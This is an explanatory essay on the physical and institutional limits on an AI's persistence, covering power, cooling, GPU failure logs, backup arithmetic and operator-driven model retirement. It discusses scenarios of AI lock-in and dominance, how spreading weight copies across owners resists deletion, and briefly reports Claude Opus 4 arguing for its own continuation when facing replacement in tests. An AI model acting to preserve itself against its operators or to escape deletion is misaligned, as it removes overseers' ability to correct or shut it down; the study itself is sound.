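# Hardware, power and human operators as limits on how long an AI can persist

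## What an AI needs to keep running, and what it means for it to last

An artificial intelligence (AI) of the kind behind today's chatbots consists of a very large file of numbers and the computers that run it. The file does not age, but the computers do, and they sit in buildings that people have to power, cool and repair. To persist, meaning to continue to exist and be able to act over time, an AI needs both the file and working computers.

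Writers often say that AI has an advantage over human rulers because it does not tire, grow old or die. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* (2014) that brains tire after a few hours of work and start to decay permanently after a few decades, and that microprocessors have neither limit. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage. Geoffrey Hinton (2023) went further in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, calling a model "immortal" because exactly the same model can run on physically different machines. Some writers infer that an AI could keep the same goals for millions of years.

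The opposing argument is that AI systems depend on people and infrastructure. Present systems take their electricity from an external grid, as a post on the AI Impacts blog points out. People run the grid's power plants and manufacture replacements for the many parts that break. On this argument, an AI that killed everyone today would also cause its own end. A human leader ages and dies but doesn't need a data center, though leaders also depend on other people for food, protection and obedience. It is hard to judge whether an AI's dependence cancels its advantage over a human leader without knowing what the AI depends on and which part of it has to survive.

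### The chain behind one answer

When someone asks a chatbot to summarize a contract, the request goes to a data center, where a routing program passes it to a "worker". *LUMEN* (Cao, Han and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how these systems recover from failures, defines a worker as one complete copy of the model's weights that can answer requests on its own. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model. A copy of them stays in storage, and a worker has to load them into the memory of its chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), before it can answer anything. The largest models do not fit on one GPU, so engineers spread a single worker over several, and if any one of them fails, the whole worker stops.

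The worker first reads the contract, then writes the summary one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new token, it keeps intermediate results in the key-value cache, its working memory for the conversation. This cache can take up more than 300 gigabytes for a long input, according to *GhostServe* (2026), a paper on ways to protect it. In most systems the cache exists only in GPU memory, so it is lost when the worker fails.

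A loss of power shows sooner than the loss of anything else an AI needs to keep running. Most desktop computers can keep running through a dip in voltage for only a tenth of a second or less, according to EPRI's *Low-Voltage Ride-Through Performance of a Modified Personal Computer Power Supply*, an older brief from an American electricity research institute. Data centers therefore put batteries between the grid and the machines. The Tri-Service Electrical Working Group's *Static Uninterruptible Power Supply (UPS)* (2019) describes an arrangement in which the batteries carry the load only until an engine generator starts. That can take up to 10 seconds, according to Mission Critical's *What's Hiding in High Density Deployments*, a trade-press article. The generator then runs for as long as it has fuel, which usually means hours or days without deliveries.

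Cooling has less protection because owners generally leave the cooling machinery off the batteries to save money, according to the same Mission Critical article. It therefore stops until the generator takes over, and ten seconds is a large part of the time a busy server has before it overheats. *Failure Analysis of Direct Liquid Cooling System in Data Centers* (Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia, 2017) describes a test in which the pumps that pushed coolant past the processors were switched off. A fully loaded server reached its heat limit after 23 seconds with coolant at 45°C, and after 34 seconds with coolant at 20°C. It then slowed itself down to shed heat, which made it much less useful. An idle server had five or six minutes. The test used ordinary processors, and AI chips that run hotter probably leave less time, since the lowest-powered servers in the test did not reach the limit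 within a minute.

Cundall's *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* explains that a tank of chilled water can provide cooling while the chillers restart, but this works only if the water reaches the chips. In the 2017 test, the servers overheated even though the building's chilled water kept flowing, because the last pair of pumps had stopped.

Losing the outside network connection cuts users off immediately but doesn't harm the machines. A broken connection inside the building can stop a worker whose chips are in different machines, because the chips have to exchange results for every token.

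The loss of technicians and spare parts would take longer to show. Cao and colleagues cite records of several hardware incidents a day in large clusters, so a big site without repair staff would start losing capacity on the first day. It might keep answering requests, more slowly, for weeks or months, until a shared part that is hard to replace failed, such as a transformer or a main pump. This is a rough guess, and the time would depend heavily on how many spare parts and how much backup equipment the site had. The loss of chip factories would take the longest to have an effect. If they all closed tomorrow, the installed chips would keep working, and the shortage would grow over years as they wore out.

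An AI also depends on its operator, the company or body that controls the computers, pays for the electricity and decides what runs. The operator can withdraw a model's compute (the chips and the time on them) in minutes, even when every machine is working, and it needs no hostile motive to do so. For example, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) that it retires old models to make room for new ones because the cost and complexity of keeping models available to the public rise roughly in line with the number of models.

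People work at nearly every link of this chain. In the Asterisk interview *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra uses the term "self-sufficient AI" for systems with enough mines, factories and robots of their own to do without people.

### Four layers that can end separately

"The AI survived" can mean at least four different things.

| Layer | What it is | What ends it | Nearest human parallel |
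|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The chips and the machines around them | Wear, heat, fire, lack of parts | The body |
| Running copy | One active process using the weights, with its own working memory and task | A crash, a power cut, a stop command | An individual mind, which in humans ends with the body |
| Weights | The stored file of numbers, which any suitable computer can run | Deletion of every copy | A movement or institution that new people can carry on |
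| Position | The access, resources and authority the AI holds | Retirement, revoked access, replacement by a rival | Tenure in office |

A power cut can end a running copy without destroying the model's weights. Suppose a copy has spent six hours repairing a company's software when the grid fails and the generator does not start. GPU memory needs power to hold its contents, so the copy's working memory is lost and the copy ends. The weights are still on disk, and the operator can load them and start a new copy when the power returns, or sooner in another city. The new copy will have only the records of those six hours that someone saved. A short conversation loses little if the routing program has kept the text, because another worker can process it again from the beginning. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, users waited an average of 24 to 29 seconds for the new answer to begin.

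If the operator instead deletes the weights and every backup, nobody can start that model again, even though the power is on and the chips are intact. A second training run on the same data would in practice produce a similar model with different weights. Deletion is final only if it reaches every copy, including the complete copy in the chips of any worker still running and any copies that people have stolen or downloaded.

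A human mind cannot be separated from its body in this way. Hinton calls computation "mortal" when it relies on the quirks of one particular piece of hardware. A newer machine can acquire the older one's knowledge only by slowly learning to imitate it, and whatever has not been passed on is lost when the older hardware fails. Brains work the same way, so when a general dies, their experience is lost except for what they managed to teach.

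But human rule can also outlast the ruler. When autocrats die in office, their regimes usually survive, according to *When Dictators Die*, an article in the *Journal of Democracy*, whereas most other changes of leader create openings for regime change. Comparing one mortal ruler with an undying file is therefore lopsided, because the file is more like the regime and the ruler is more like a running copy that holds a position.

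Position is the layer most like ordinary politics, where a president can lose an election and remain in good health. Similarly, Anthropic released Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, but the weights survived. The model lost only part of its position, since paying subscribers can still use it and others can request access.

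Running copies are less clearly separated than the table suggests. One copy can run on many chips, and a single chip can serve many copies. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, observes that GPU clusters often interweave the computations for different conversations. Successive replies in one conversation may also come from different machines. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers concludes that a user talks to a virtual entity bound to the memory thread of a conversation, rather than to the abstract model or a piece of hardware. If he is right, the same entity may continue when a conversation moves to a new worker after a crash, even though the original process has ended.

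### Whether a successor is the same AI

Operators often replace models, and whether a replacement ends an AI depends on what one takes the AI to be. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) describes five things a language model's "I" could refer to, each of which ends under different conditions. If the "I" is the weights, it ends when no exact copy of them exists. If it is one running process, it ends when that process does, even if another process replays the same conversation. A model family ends when it has no members left, a goal ends when no system pursues it, and a set of preferences ends when nothing has them.

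If an operator deletes an old model and installs a successor from the same family with the same objective, something has ended for good according to the first two views, but nothing has according to the family and goal views. On the preference view, whether anything has ended depends on how the successor turned out.

For an AI that holds power, the most important distinction is between its goals lasting and its weights lasting. If only its goals must continue, replacement need not mean death, and a more capable successor might even serve those goals better. The handover is risky because the successor must actually share the goals, and training does not reliably produce the goals that anyone intends. If this particular model must continue, replacement may well mean death, or at best indefinite storage. Its time in power is then also short, given that Claude Opus 3 was retired about 22 months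 after its release, while the Claude family continued.

Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4, in fictional test scenarios, argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially when the replacement did not share its values. This behavior does not settle whether an AI lasts through its weights or its goals. A model that cared only about its goals would have had little reason to object to a successor with the same values, whereas concern only for its weights would have led it to object equally to any successor.

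The companies' published rules don't settle the question either. Hao and Ho find that OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution, which set out how the companies' models should behave, leave the boundary of the model's self undefined or explicitly open. Hao and Ho also trained each of the five self-conceptions into openly available models, so the answer may differ from one AI to the next. Both readings are still possible, and they give very different lifespans for the same sequence of events.

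### Failure rates, spares and shared causes

Engineers describe durability with a failure rate, the chance per unit of time that something working now will stop working. If 50 of the 1,000 GPUs in a hall fail in a year, the failure rate is 50 divided by 1,000, or 5% per GPU per year. The mean time between failures is the inverse, 1 divided by 0.05, or one failure for every 20 years that a GPU runs. The technicians in the hall still see a failure about once a week, because the 1,000 GPUs together run for 1,000 GPU-years every year. The same arithmetic applies to a whole site, or to a ruler's yearly chance of losing office.

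The twenty-year figure for a GPU is a mean time between failures, not an expected lifespan. It assumes a constant failure rate, which holds only in the middle of a product's life, as IEEE's *Mean Time Between Failures (mtbf)* explains. New parts fail more often because some have manufacturing defects, and old parts fail more often because of fatigue and corrosion, according to IEEE's *Failure Rate*. If one 25-year-old in a thousand dies each year, roughly the American figure, the same calculation gives a mean time between failures of 1,000 years, far longer than anyone lives. Because hardware also ages, a model can outlast it only if someone keeps supplying newer machines.

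The usual protection is redundancy, which means keeping spare parts, copies or sites so that losing one does not stop the whole system. It works to the extent that the spares fail independently. A common-cause failure is a single event that removes several of them together. Cao and colleagues give the example of a machine that hosts several workers, all of which go down at once if the machine crashes or loses power.

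Copies can also be lost together because they have the same owner. Ten copies of a file in ten cities are safe from any one fire, but if a single company owns them all, one bankruptcy or court order could still remove them. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of every model it releases publicly for at least as long as the company exists. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz relays the objection that this makes the models' survival depend on the company's, and suggests arranging for someone else to take over the duty if the company fails.

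## Theory: what backup copies and repair can and cannot do

A machine can be far more reliable than its parts if the parts fail independently and something keeps correcting their errors. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how in his lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), when computers ran on vacuum tubes. He treated error as a normal part of computing and looked for designs that would keep errors from building up.

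His simplest method is a vote. Three identical machines do the same yes-or-no calculation, and another part passes on the majority answer. If each machine is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1² × 0.9 for exactly two wrong answers, plus 0.1³ for three). But the part that counts the votes can fail too. If it errs 1% of the time, the final answer is wrong about 3.7% of the time, and adding more machines cannot bring that below 1%.

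A long calculation needs a vote among copies after every step. Von Neumann found that repeated voting holds errors down only if the part that takes the vote errs less than one time in six. Above that rate, the answers drift toward chance. The version he could prove would work for any circuit needed parts that err less than 0.73% of the time, and it tripled the number of parts for each further step, which ruled it out for long calculations.

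Von Neumann therefore proposed carrying each signal on a bundle of thousands of lines. After every operation, extra parts mix the lines randomly and output the majority value of small groups of them, which brings most of the bundle back into agreement before new errors arrive. With parts that err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. This was impractical in 1952, because a computer with 2,500 tubes would have needed 14,000 lines per signal to run for eight hours between errors. Von Neumann also conceded that his assumption of a constant error rate was unrealistic, because real parts differ from one another and change with time and use.

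The same principle protects stored files with much less overhead. Suppose a model's weights fill one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, and each bit has a 1 in 100 billion chance of flipping each day. A single copy picks up about 80 wrong bits a day. If a program compares three copies every day and resets each bit to the majority value, an error gets through only when two copies of the same bit flip on the same day, which happens about once in 1.1 million years. Without the daily comparison, a majority vote among the three copies would get about 320 bits wrong after a thousand years.

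### The arithmetic of losing and replacing copies

Voting among bits doesn't help if a fire burns all three copies, so an operator also has to spread them over several sites. Suppose an accident destroys the copy at each site once every ten years on average, a failure rate of 0.1 per year. This figure is invented to keep the arithmetic simple, and the calculation assumes that the rate is constant and that the sites fail independently.

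If each copy has a failure rate of 0.1 per year and nobody replaces lost copies, a single copy lasts 10 years on average. With three copies, the combined failure rate is 0.3, so the first loss comes after an average of 1/0.3, or 3.3 years. The second takes another 1/0.2, or 5 years, and the last copy survives for 10 more, which makes about 18 years in total. For n copies the mean is (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n)/0.1, or about 29 years for ten copies. Each extra copy adds only the wait for the first loss, which gets shorter as the number of copies grows. An operator who wanted a mean of 100 years would need more than 12,000 copies.

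Replacement changes the result completely. Suppose staff restore a lost copy from a surviving one in a week on average, a repair rate of 52 per year. With two copies, the calculation goes as follows:

1. One of the two fails after 1/0.2, or 5 years on average.
2. The survivor is now alone, and either the repair finishes (rate 52) or the survivor fails too (rate 0.1). The chance that the failure comes first is 0.1/52.1, or 1 in 521.
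3. The operator therefore goes through 521 such episodes on average, counting the fatal one. Each takes 5 years plus about a week, so the mean time until both copies are gone is about 2,600 years.

With three copies, the first failure comes after 3.3 years on average. The chance that one of the other two fails before the repair finishes is 0.2/52.2, or 1 in 261, so the operator is down to a single copy about once in 870 years. Staff are then restoring two copies at once, at a combined rate of 104 a year, and the chance that the last copy fails before either is ready is 0.1/104.1, or 1 in 1,041. The average time until all three copies are lost is therefore 870 years times 1,041, or roughly 900,000 years.

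The last column of the table adds a danger that the copies share, with a rate of 0.01 per year.

| Copies | Never replaced | Replaced in a year | Replaced in a week | Replaced in a week, with a shared danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 years | 10 years | 10 years | 9 years |
| 2 | 15 years | 65 years | 2,600 years | 96 years |
| 3 | 18 years | 470 years | 907,000 years | 100 years |
| 10 | 29 years | 2.6 billion years | about 3 × 10²⁴ years | 100 years |

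These are lifetimes for the weights only, not for a running copy or a position.

Staff also have to notice a loss before they can repair it. Baker, Shah and colleagues, in *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, modeled a pair of disks on which silent faults, such as an unreadable sector, were five times as common as visible ones. If nobody looked for silent faults, the mean time to data loss was 32 years. Checking the same disks three times a year raised it to about 6,100 years.

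### Causes that reach every copy

The figure of 3 × 10²⁴ years, which is far longer than the age of the universe, is not credible because it comes from assuming that the ten sites never fail from a common cause.

The rates of independent dangers can be added together. With three copies and weekly repair, separate accidents destroy the whole set at a rate of about 0.000001 per year, which gives a mean survival time of 907,000 years. Adding an event that destroys every copy at once, at a rate of 0.01 per year, raises the total to 0.010001 and cuts the mean to about 100 years. Even a hundred copies would barely change that mean, because the shared danger accounts for almost all of the total rate. Halving the shared danger would double it.

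Most real cases fall between fully independent failures and a single event that destroys every copy. Baker and colleagues represent this with a correlation factor, a fraction that shortens the expected time to the next failure once one copy has failed. In their disk example, making the second failure ten times as likely cut the mean lifetime from about 6,100 years to 613. In their formula for several copies, each additional copy multiplies the mean lifetime by the correlation factor times the ratio of the time between failures to the repair time. For the sites above, that multiplier is 520 if failures are independent. If one failure makes the next 520 times as likely, the multiplier is 1 and the extra copy does not lengthen the mean lifetime.

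Copies of an AI's weights most obviously share an operator. Baker and colleagues point out that system administrators can usually destroy or change data without restriction, so one person's mistake can reach every copy under the same management. A government order can reach further, because it may bind several operators at once. Shared software exposes all the copies to the same bug or attack. If one key encrypts all the copies, losing it makes them all useless.

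Losing a shared chip supply, by contrast, leaves the existing copies intact but stops repairs everywhere. If replacement ended for good, the expected survival time of the three copies would fall from 907,000 years to 18. Repairs can also stop at a single site when people can't get to the machines. Baker and colleagues recount that after the attacks of September 11, 2001, a New York data center's backup site took over correctly, but staff could not reach it and it eventually stopped.

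Dividing copies between owners can therefore protect them better than adding sites. Suppose two unconnected companies each hold a full set, each has a 1% yearly chance of losing its whole set, and a survivor needs a year on average to find a new partner. The two-copy calculation, with companies in place of sites, gives a mean of about 5,150 years until both sets are lost, compared with 100 years for a single company. Any risks the two companies still share limit how high that figure can go.

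Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, asked whether copying could make survival permanent. A fixed number of copies cannot, because even a tiny yearly chance of losing them all will come up eventually. But the number only has to grow with the logarithm of time. Suppose each copy has a 10% chance of failing in any year and the operator replaces losses at the end of the year. The operator starts with two copies and adds one after 5 years, another after 25, another after 125 and so on. After a million years the operator would have only ten copies, yet the set would have about a 91% chance of surviving forever. Each extra copy makes a total loss in any year ten times less likely, while the period it has to cover is only five times as long, so the risks add up to a finite sum.

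Sandberg and Armstrong show that this breaks down if the shared danger never shrinks toward zero. At a constant 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 37%, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. They expect shared dangers to dominate in practice. The copying system is itself a shared danger, because a fault in the program that detects missing copies can affect every copy. They suggest running several independent copying systems, which can replace one another when one goes wrong.

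### The case for an AI that lasts millions of years

Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, applies these ideas to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. It argues that AGI would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. It says little about whether anyone will build them.

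The argument begins with aging and death. When an authoritarian leader dies, the successor may have different goals, and in democracies each generation replaces the last. AGI systems would not age, and copies in many places would protect them from accidents and assassination, but only as long as someone supplied new chips.

Forethought relies on von Neumann's results to address small hardware errors. Several machines perform each part of a calculation and pass on the most common answer. The hardware needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a calculation of a trillion steps needs about twice as much hardware per step as one of a million. The method assumes that values are digital and that errors occur independently. Forethought considers these assumptions reasonable for small faults, but not for an event such as a meteor strike that affects the whole computer.

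Redundancy is meant to protect an institution from local disasters, such as a meteor strike. The institution would keep its information, its AI systems and the resources it needs to recover at many sites, and would replace any site that was lost. Only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could then destroy everything. This works only if the surviving sites can rebuild the lost one, which takes machines, energy and materials as well as stored data.

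Forethought cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or a collapse without recovery. Spread evenly, that is one in a million per year. If this risk replaced the 1% shared danger in the example above, the ceiling would rise from 100 years to a million. Forethought expects an AI civilization to do better. Large asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions threaten the whole world mainly because their dust blocks sunlight and kills plants, and machines could get through those years on nuclear power or stored energy. Pandemics would not infect them. This all assumes that the machines need no human workers. If they did, a famine or pandemic that killed their technicians would threaten the machines too.

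The remaining threat is deliberate action, which Forethought deals with largely by assumption. It assumes an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, whose loyal AI systems perform every task it needs, including producing energy and materials. Nobody outside the institution can then withdraw anything it depends on, so the operator, the courts and the chip suppliers are no longer shared dangers. No present AI is anywhere near this position. The argument is about how long an AI could last after reaching it, and gives little reason to expect a long life before then. Even for a dominant institution, Forethought names cybersecurity as its main uncertainty, because centralized power might allow a single hack to cause trouble worldwide.

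An AI could also lose its goals while its hardware keeps working. Error correction ensures that a machine stores data and runs programs correctly, but a system that learns may change its goals without any processing error. Forethought suggests resetting systems often to a tested state, having copies that have changed less supervise those that have learned more, and taking majority votes among copies with different experiences. Forethought is less certain of this part than of the storage argument, but is especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, partly because an institution that cared enough could halt technological and social change. Formation Research, a group that works on preventing undesirable lock-in, accepts the claim that digital systems could preserve values without error, and adds that nobody has worked explicitly on the idea since.

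### Decaying media and faulty factories

Stored data tend not to last unless someone maintains them. Studies cited by Baker and colleagues found that CD-ROMs sold as reliable for decades, or even 75 to 100 years, were often good for only two to five years. Rosenthal (2010) questions the common belief that a few backups and occasional checksums (short codes that reveal whether a file has changed) are enough to keep data safe. According to Gács (1986), a paper on computing with unreliable parts, information held anywhere during a computation also decays and needs active maintenance.

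*AGI and Lock-in* addresses this with a plan in which the institution's AI systems replace damaged sites one by one and produce the energy and materials to do so, rather than sealing an archive and leaving it alone. This is a good answer for an institution that has such an economy, but it means that the weights can last for millions of years only if mines, power plants and factories keep working that long too. If the AI depends on people to run these, even very good error-correcting codes cannot guarantee that its weights will last.

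In the LessWrong post *the convergent dynamic we missed*, Remmelt examines whether a machine economy could keep itself working. Every physical part wears out, so a self-maintaining AI has to make its own replacements, which requires the right conditions in mines, chemical plants, chip factories and assembly plants. A flipped bit is simple to correct because it has only two possible values and other copies show which is right, but no such reference copy exists for the combined side effects of thousands of factories. Remmelt adds that a system for catching faults removes only those it can detect, leaving the rest to spread.

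A commenter defending the opposite view replied that a large population of AI copies could keep checking one another's entire software and switch off any copy that became corrupted. Remmelt answered that success with bits can't be extrapolated to viruses, to a neural network's false outputs or to interactions across automated production. Remmelt seems to be right on this point, because comparing software doesn't reveal a contaminated chemical or a design flaw that every copy shares. Such a flaw could be in every new chip before anyone noticed it.

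The commenter's better argument was that billions of uncoordinated people with unreliable brains already keep an industrial civilization going, so an AI could at least copy what they do. Factories don't need perfect error correction to survive, because they can scrap bad parts, buy from another supplier and change a process after it fails. Forethought similarly points out that humans already provide material support on a very large scale, and that AGI would by definition be at least as good as humans at each task.

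Remmelt predicts that the machines will persist, but that parts which happen to promote their own production will multiply, whatever the AI's original goals were, until the environment suits machines and kills humans. If that is correct, the machinery would outlast the AI's goals, so it would not have the kind of stability that Forethought describes. Both this prediction and the confidence on the other side are speculative. Industrial civilization is only a few centuries old and people have repaired it throughout, so its history is weak evidence about whether an automated one could run for a million years.

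## Failure logs: how often AI hardware breaks and who repairs it

The calculations above used an invented failure rate of 0.1 per year, but operators of AI clusters keep logs of actual failures. According to these logs, something interrupts the work in a large cluster every few hours, but staff replace only about 1% of the GPUs a year, or less. Most faults go away when a person or a program restarts the machine.

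### One interruption every three hours

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, released in 2024, on up to 16,384 Nvidia H100 GPUs. The run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, a count that Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) repeats in its report on a newer cluster. That is one interruption every 3.1 hours. But 16,384 GPUs running for 54 days add up to 2,424 GPU-years, so the rate is only about 0.17 interruptions per GPU-year, or one every six years for a single GPU.

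Both figures are correct, and which one matters depends on how many GPUs a job needs at once. If interruptions occur at random at the Llama 3 rate, a day-long job has a 99.6% chance of finishing uninterrupted on one server with eight GPUs, but only about a 1 in 2,300 chance on the whole cluster.

Large clusters can fail often even when their parts are reliable. Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues (2026), in *MCCL*, cite an estimate that in a cluster of 100,000 GPUs whose network links each last five years on average, a link failure would stop a training job within half an hour of its start.

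An interruption is also much less serious than a dead chip. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed 78% of the interruptions to hardware. That category includes bad cables, failed network cards and memory errors that a reset clears, as well as GPUs that fail permanently.

### Counting errors and counting dead chips

On Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, critical GPU errors were far more common than GPU replacements. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers Delta's error logs for 448 A100 GPUs over 895 days and 608 H100s, the next generation, over 146 days. It counts 16,642 critical errors after merging repeated messages about the same fault, an average of 13.5 a year for each A100 and 7.5 for each H100. In the same periods, staff replaced six GPUs: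 four A100s that would not start and two H100s with memory faults that the chip could no longer work around.

Those replacements come to about 0.4% of the A100s and 0.8% of the H100s a year. These rates are based on only six cases, so the true rates could easily be twice as high. Nearly two-thirds of the errors were failed attempts to access memory, which bugs in a user's program can also cause, so the error count overstates how often the hardware was at fault.

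Each server on Delta was available more than 99% of the time, with an average of 9 to 10 minutes of downtime a day. After a failure, servers with A100s took 0.88 hours on average to return to work, and those with H100s took 2.2 hours. Some took far longer, including one that took 23 hours after an error in a GPU's control processor, most likely because staff normally let the other jobs on a machine finish before they reboot it.

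*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day for a job run repeatedly on about 32,000 GPUs. If each server holds eight GPUs, the whole job is interrupted every 2.6 hours, but the rate per GPU is about 40% lower than in the Llama 3 run. Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on its 504 B200s, which are a generation newer than the H100.

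*DumpsterCluster* (2026) describes a year of running a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. The cluster had 58 incidents, eight of which required a new part: five processors, two network cards and one GPU.

| Machines | Events in the log | Events per GPU-year | GPUs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 run, up to 16,384 H100s, 54 days | 419 interruptions | 0.17 | – |
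| Recurring job, about 32,000 GPUs | 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day | 0.10 | – |
| Lablup, 504 B200s, 55 days | 17 failures | 0.22 | at least 1 |
| Delta, 448 A100s, 895 days | 14,821 critical errors | 13.5 | 4 |
| Delta, 608 H100s, 146 days | 1,821 critical errors | 7.5 | 2 |
| *DumpsterCluster*, 128 V100s, one year | 58 incidents | 0.45 | 1 |

Each log in the table counts something different, so the table is a poor guide to which chip is best. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (2025), which pooled logs from 10,693 GPUs in three supercomputers, warns that differences between systems and their error records make fair comparison difficult.

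The same care is necessary with the often-cited figure that 2–5% of servers have a hardware failure each month. *ReviveMoE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites this figure, which comes from *The infrastructure powering IBM's Gen AI model development* (2024), IBM's account of its own machines. It can't be compared directly with Delta's replacement rate, because a server contains several GPUs and many other parts. With eight GPUs to a server, 2–5% a month is 0.03 to 0.075 failures per GPU-year, lower than the rate in the Llama 3 run.

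Memory has become a weak point in the newer logs. It was the largest single cause of interruptions in the 32,000-GPU job, at 23%. On Delta, an H100 had an uncorrectable memory error about once in 10 years of running, and an A100 about once in 32. Cui and colleagues think this is mainly because the H100 has more than twice as much memory. The H100s did better in other respects. Their control processors failed three times in the whole period, against 3,857 times for the A100s, and the links between them did not fail at all. So newer chips can be less reliable than old ones in some parts and more reliable in others, although Arfeen and colleagues expect higher failure rates from the latest racks because they contain more memory and more cables.

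### Why training stops and a service carries on

Engineers divide the model and the data for a training run among thousands of GPUs. The GPUs exchange results at every step, so when one stops responding, the others have to wait.

The newest systems make this worse by linking up to 72 GPUs so closely that they work as one unit. Suppose a cluster of 32,000 GPUs runs in groups of 64, and 32 GPUs in different groups fail. Only 0.1% of the chips are broken, but all 32 groups stop, which idles about 2,000 GPUs, or 6% of the cluster. Arfeen and colleagues simulated such a cluster with the Llama 3 failure rate and hardware repairs that took three to five days. More than 0.1% of its GPUs were out of action 81% of the time, and keeping the run at full size would have required about 2,500 spares. They propose letting a damaged group continue with its remaining chips, which reduces the loss to about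 3%.

Operators save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights and other data a training run needs to resume, so that they don't have to start over after a failure. In the cluster Lablup studied, saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds, and operators saved one every 2 hours and 13 minutes for most of the run. Twenty-three training sessions that ended abnormally lost an average of 59 minutes of work each.

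Saving checkpoints more often would have wasted less time. If saving takes time *d*, the interval between checkpoints is *T*, and the mean time between failures is *M*, the share of time lost is roughly *d/T* for saving plus *T/2M* for repeating work, since a failure falls on average halfway between two checkpoints. The sum is smallest when *T* is the square root of 2*dM*. Lablup put *M* at 56.2 hours, which gives a best interval of 45 minutes. The run would have lost 1.3% of its time to saving and repeated work at that interval, compared with the 2.2% it lost at the interval the operators used. Neither loss is a serious threat to the model, because a crash erases only the learning since the last checkpoint.

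Restarting is slower than saving a checkpoint, because loading the checkpoint and data took a median of 31 minutes. The job could start only if 60 of the cluster's 63 servers were free, which left three spares. The operators had set some jobs to retry automatically about every ten minutes. Automatic retries restarted training in 4 of 12 cases, with a median downtime of 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when people restarted the job. Downtime with manual restarts varied far more, reaching 53 hours, because some failures happened at night or on a weekend.

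But retrying only works if the cause of the failure is gone. One job failed 30 times in a row. In another case, technicians replaced some hardware but nobody renewed the GPU software licenses, so the repaired servers could not rejoin the cluster and retries failed for hours.

Cui and colleagues used Delta's failure data to simulate a month-long job that needs all 608 H100s. If recovering from each failure took 2.2 hours, the operator would need about 31 extra GPUs, or 5%, to keep the job available 99.9% of the time. If recovery took five minutes, 2% would be enough.

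A service that answers users is much less exposed to hardware failures, because it usually consists of many workers that run independently. If a GPU failure stops one of 100 workers, the service loses 1% of its capacity until that worker restarts, and the routing program sends the affected requests to the other 99.

Some very large models, however, need a single worker that covers dozens or hundreds of chips. Li and colleagues built a system at Huawei that helps such a worker recover when one of its chips fails. When a chip stops sending its regular signal, the system pauses the worker, moves the chip's requests and their text so far elsewhere, reconnects the remaining chips and continues. On 80 chips running DeepSeek V3, recovery took 10 seconds, compared with 83 for a full restart. The worker can also continue with part of the model missing. DeepSeek V3 divides much of its network into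 "experts", only a few of which process any given token, and losing one thirty-second of them barely reduced its accuracy. The system handles only one failed chip at a time and does not cover the loss of several servers at once.

### Faults that raise no alarm

Some hardware keeps working but gets slower. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (Borrill, 2026) describes how a connection inside a server can drop to less than a tenth of its normal speed without triggering an error. In a training run, one such machine slows down all the others.

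People often find these faults by noticing that something seems wrong. In Lablup's cluster, operators saw that some training sessions ran slower than others and began keeping suspect servers out of the large jobs. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions. A fleet average can therefore be misleading, since a few bad machines may cause much of the trouble and removing them helps a lot.

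Silent data corruption is worse, because the chip returns a wrong answer at normal speed. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated a data-center GPU in which individual circuits were stuck at 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs on it. Only about 1% of the resulting errors produced an infinity or an invalid number, which software can easily spot, and the rest looked like ordinary numbers. Fewer than 40% of the bit-flip events changed only one bit, so a test that flips one random bit at a time misrepresents how a faulty GPU behaves. The simulation does not show how often silent errors happen.

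The majority voting described in the previous section can fail if the same faulty circuit handles every repetition of a calculation, because it may produce the same wrong answer each time. The repetitions therefore have to run on different chips, which multiplies hardware costs. An operator who uses only one chip can still detect a fault by testing the chip regularly, but this won't correct the errors it made before the test.

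### What the repair staff do

A repair usually begins in software. On Delta, the server stops accepting new jobs, finishes or cancels the ones it has, reboots and runs a health check. If it passes, it returns to service without anyone having to touch it. If it fails, staff test the GPU further and replace it if necessary.

The physical work is often simple. When a GPU disappears from its server's list of devices, the cause is frequently a loose connection or a contact damaged by repeated heating and cooling. A technician may only need to take the card out and put it back. Otherwise, the technician swaps parts until the fault goes away and sends the bad one back to the manufacturer. Other staff maintain the pumps, filters, coolant and power equipment that all the servers share.

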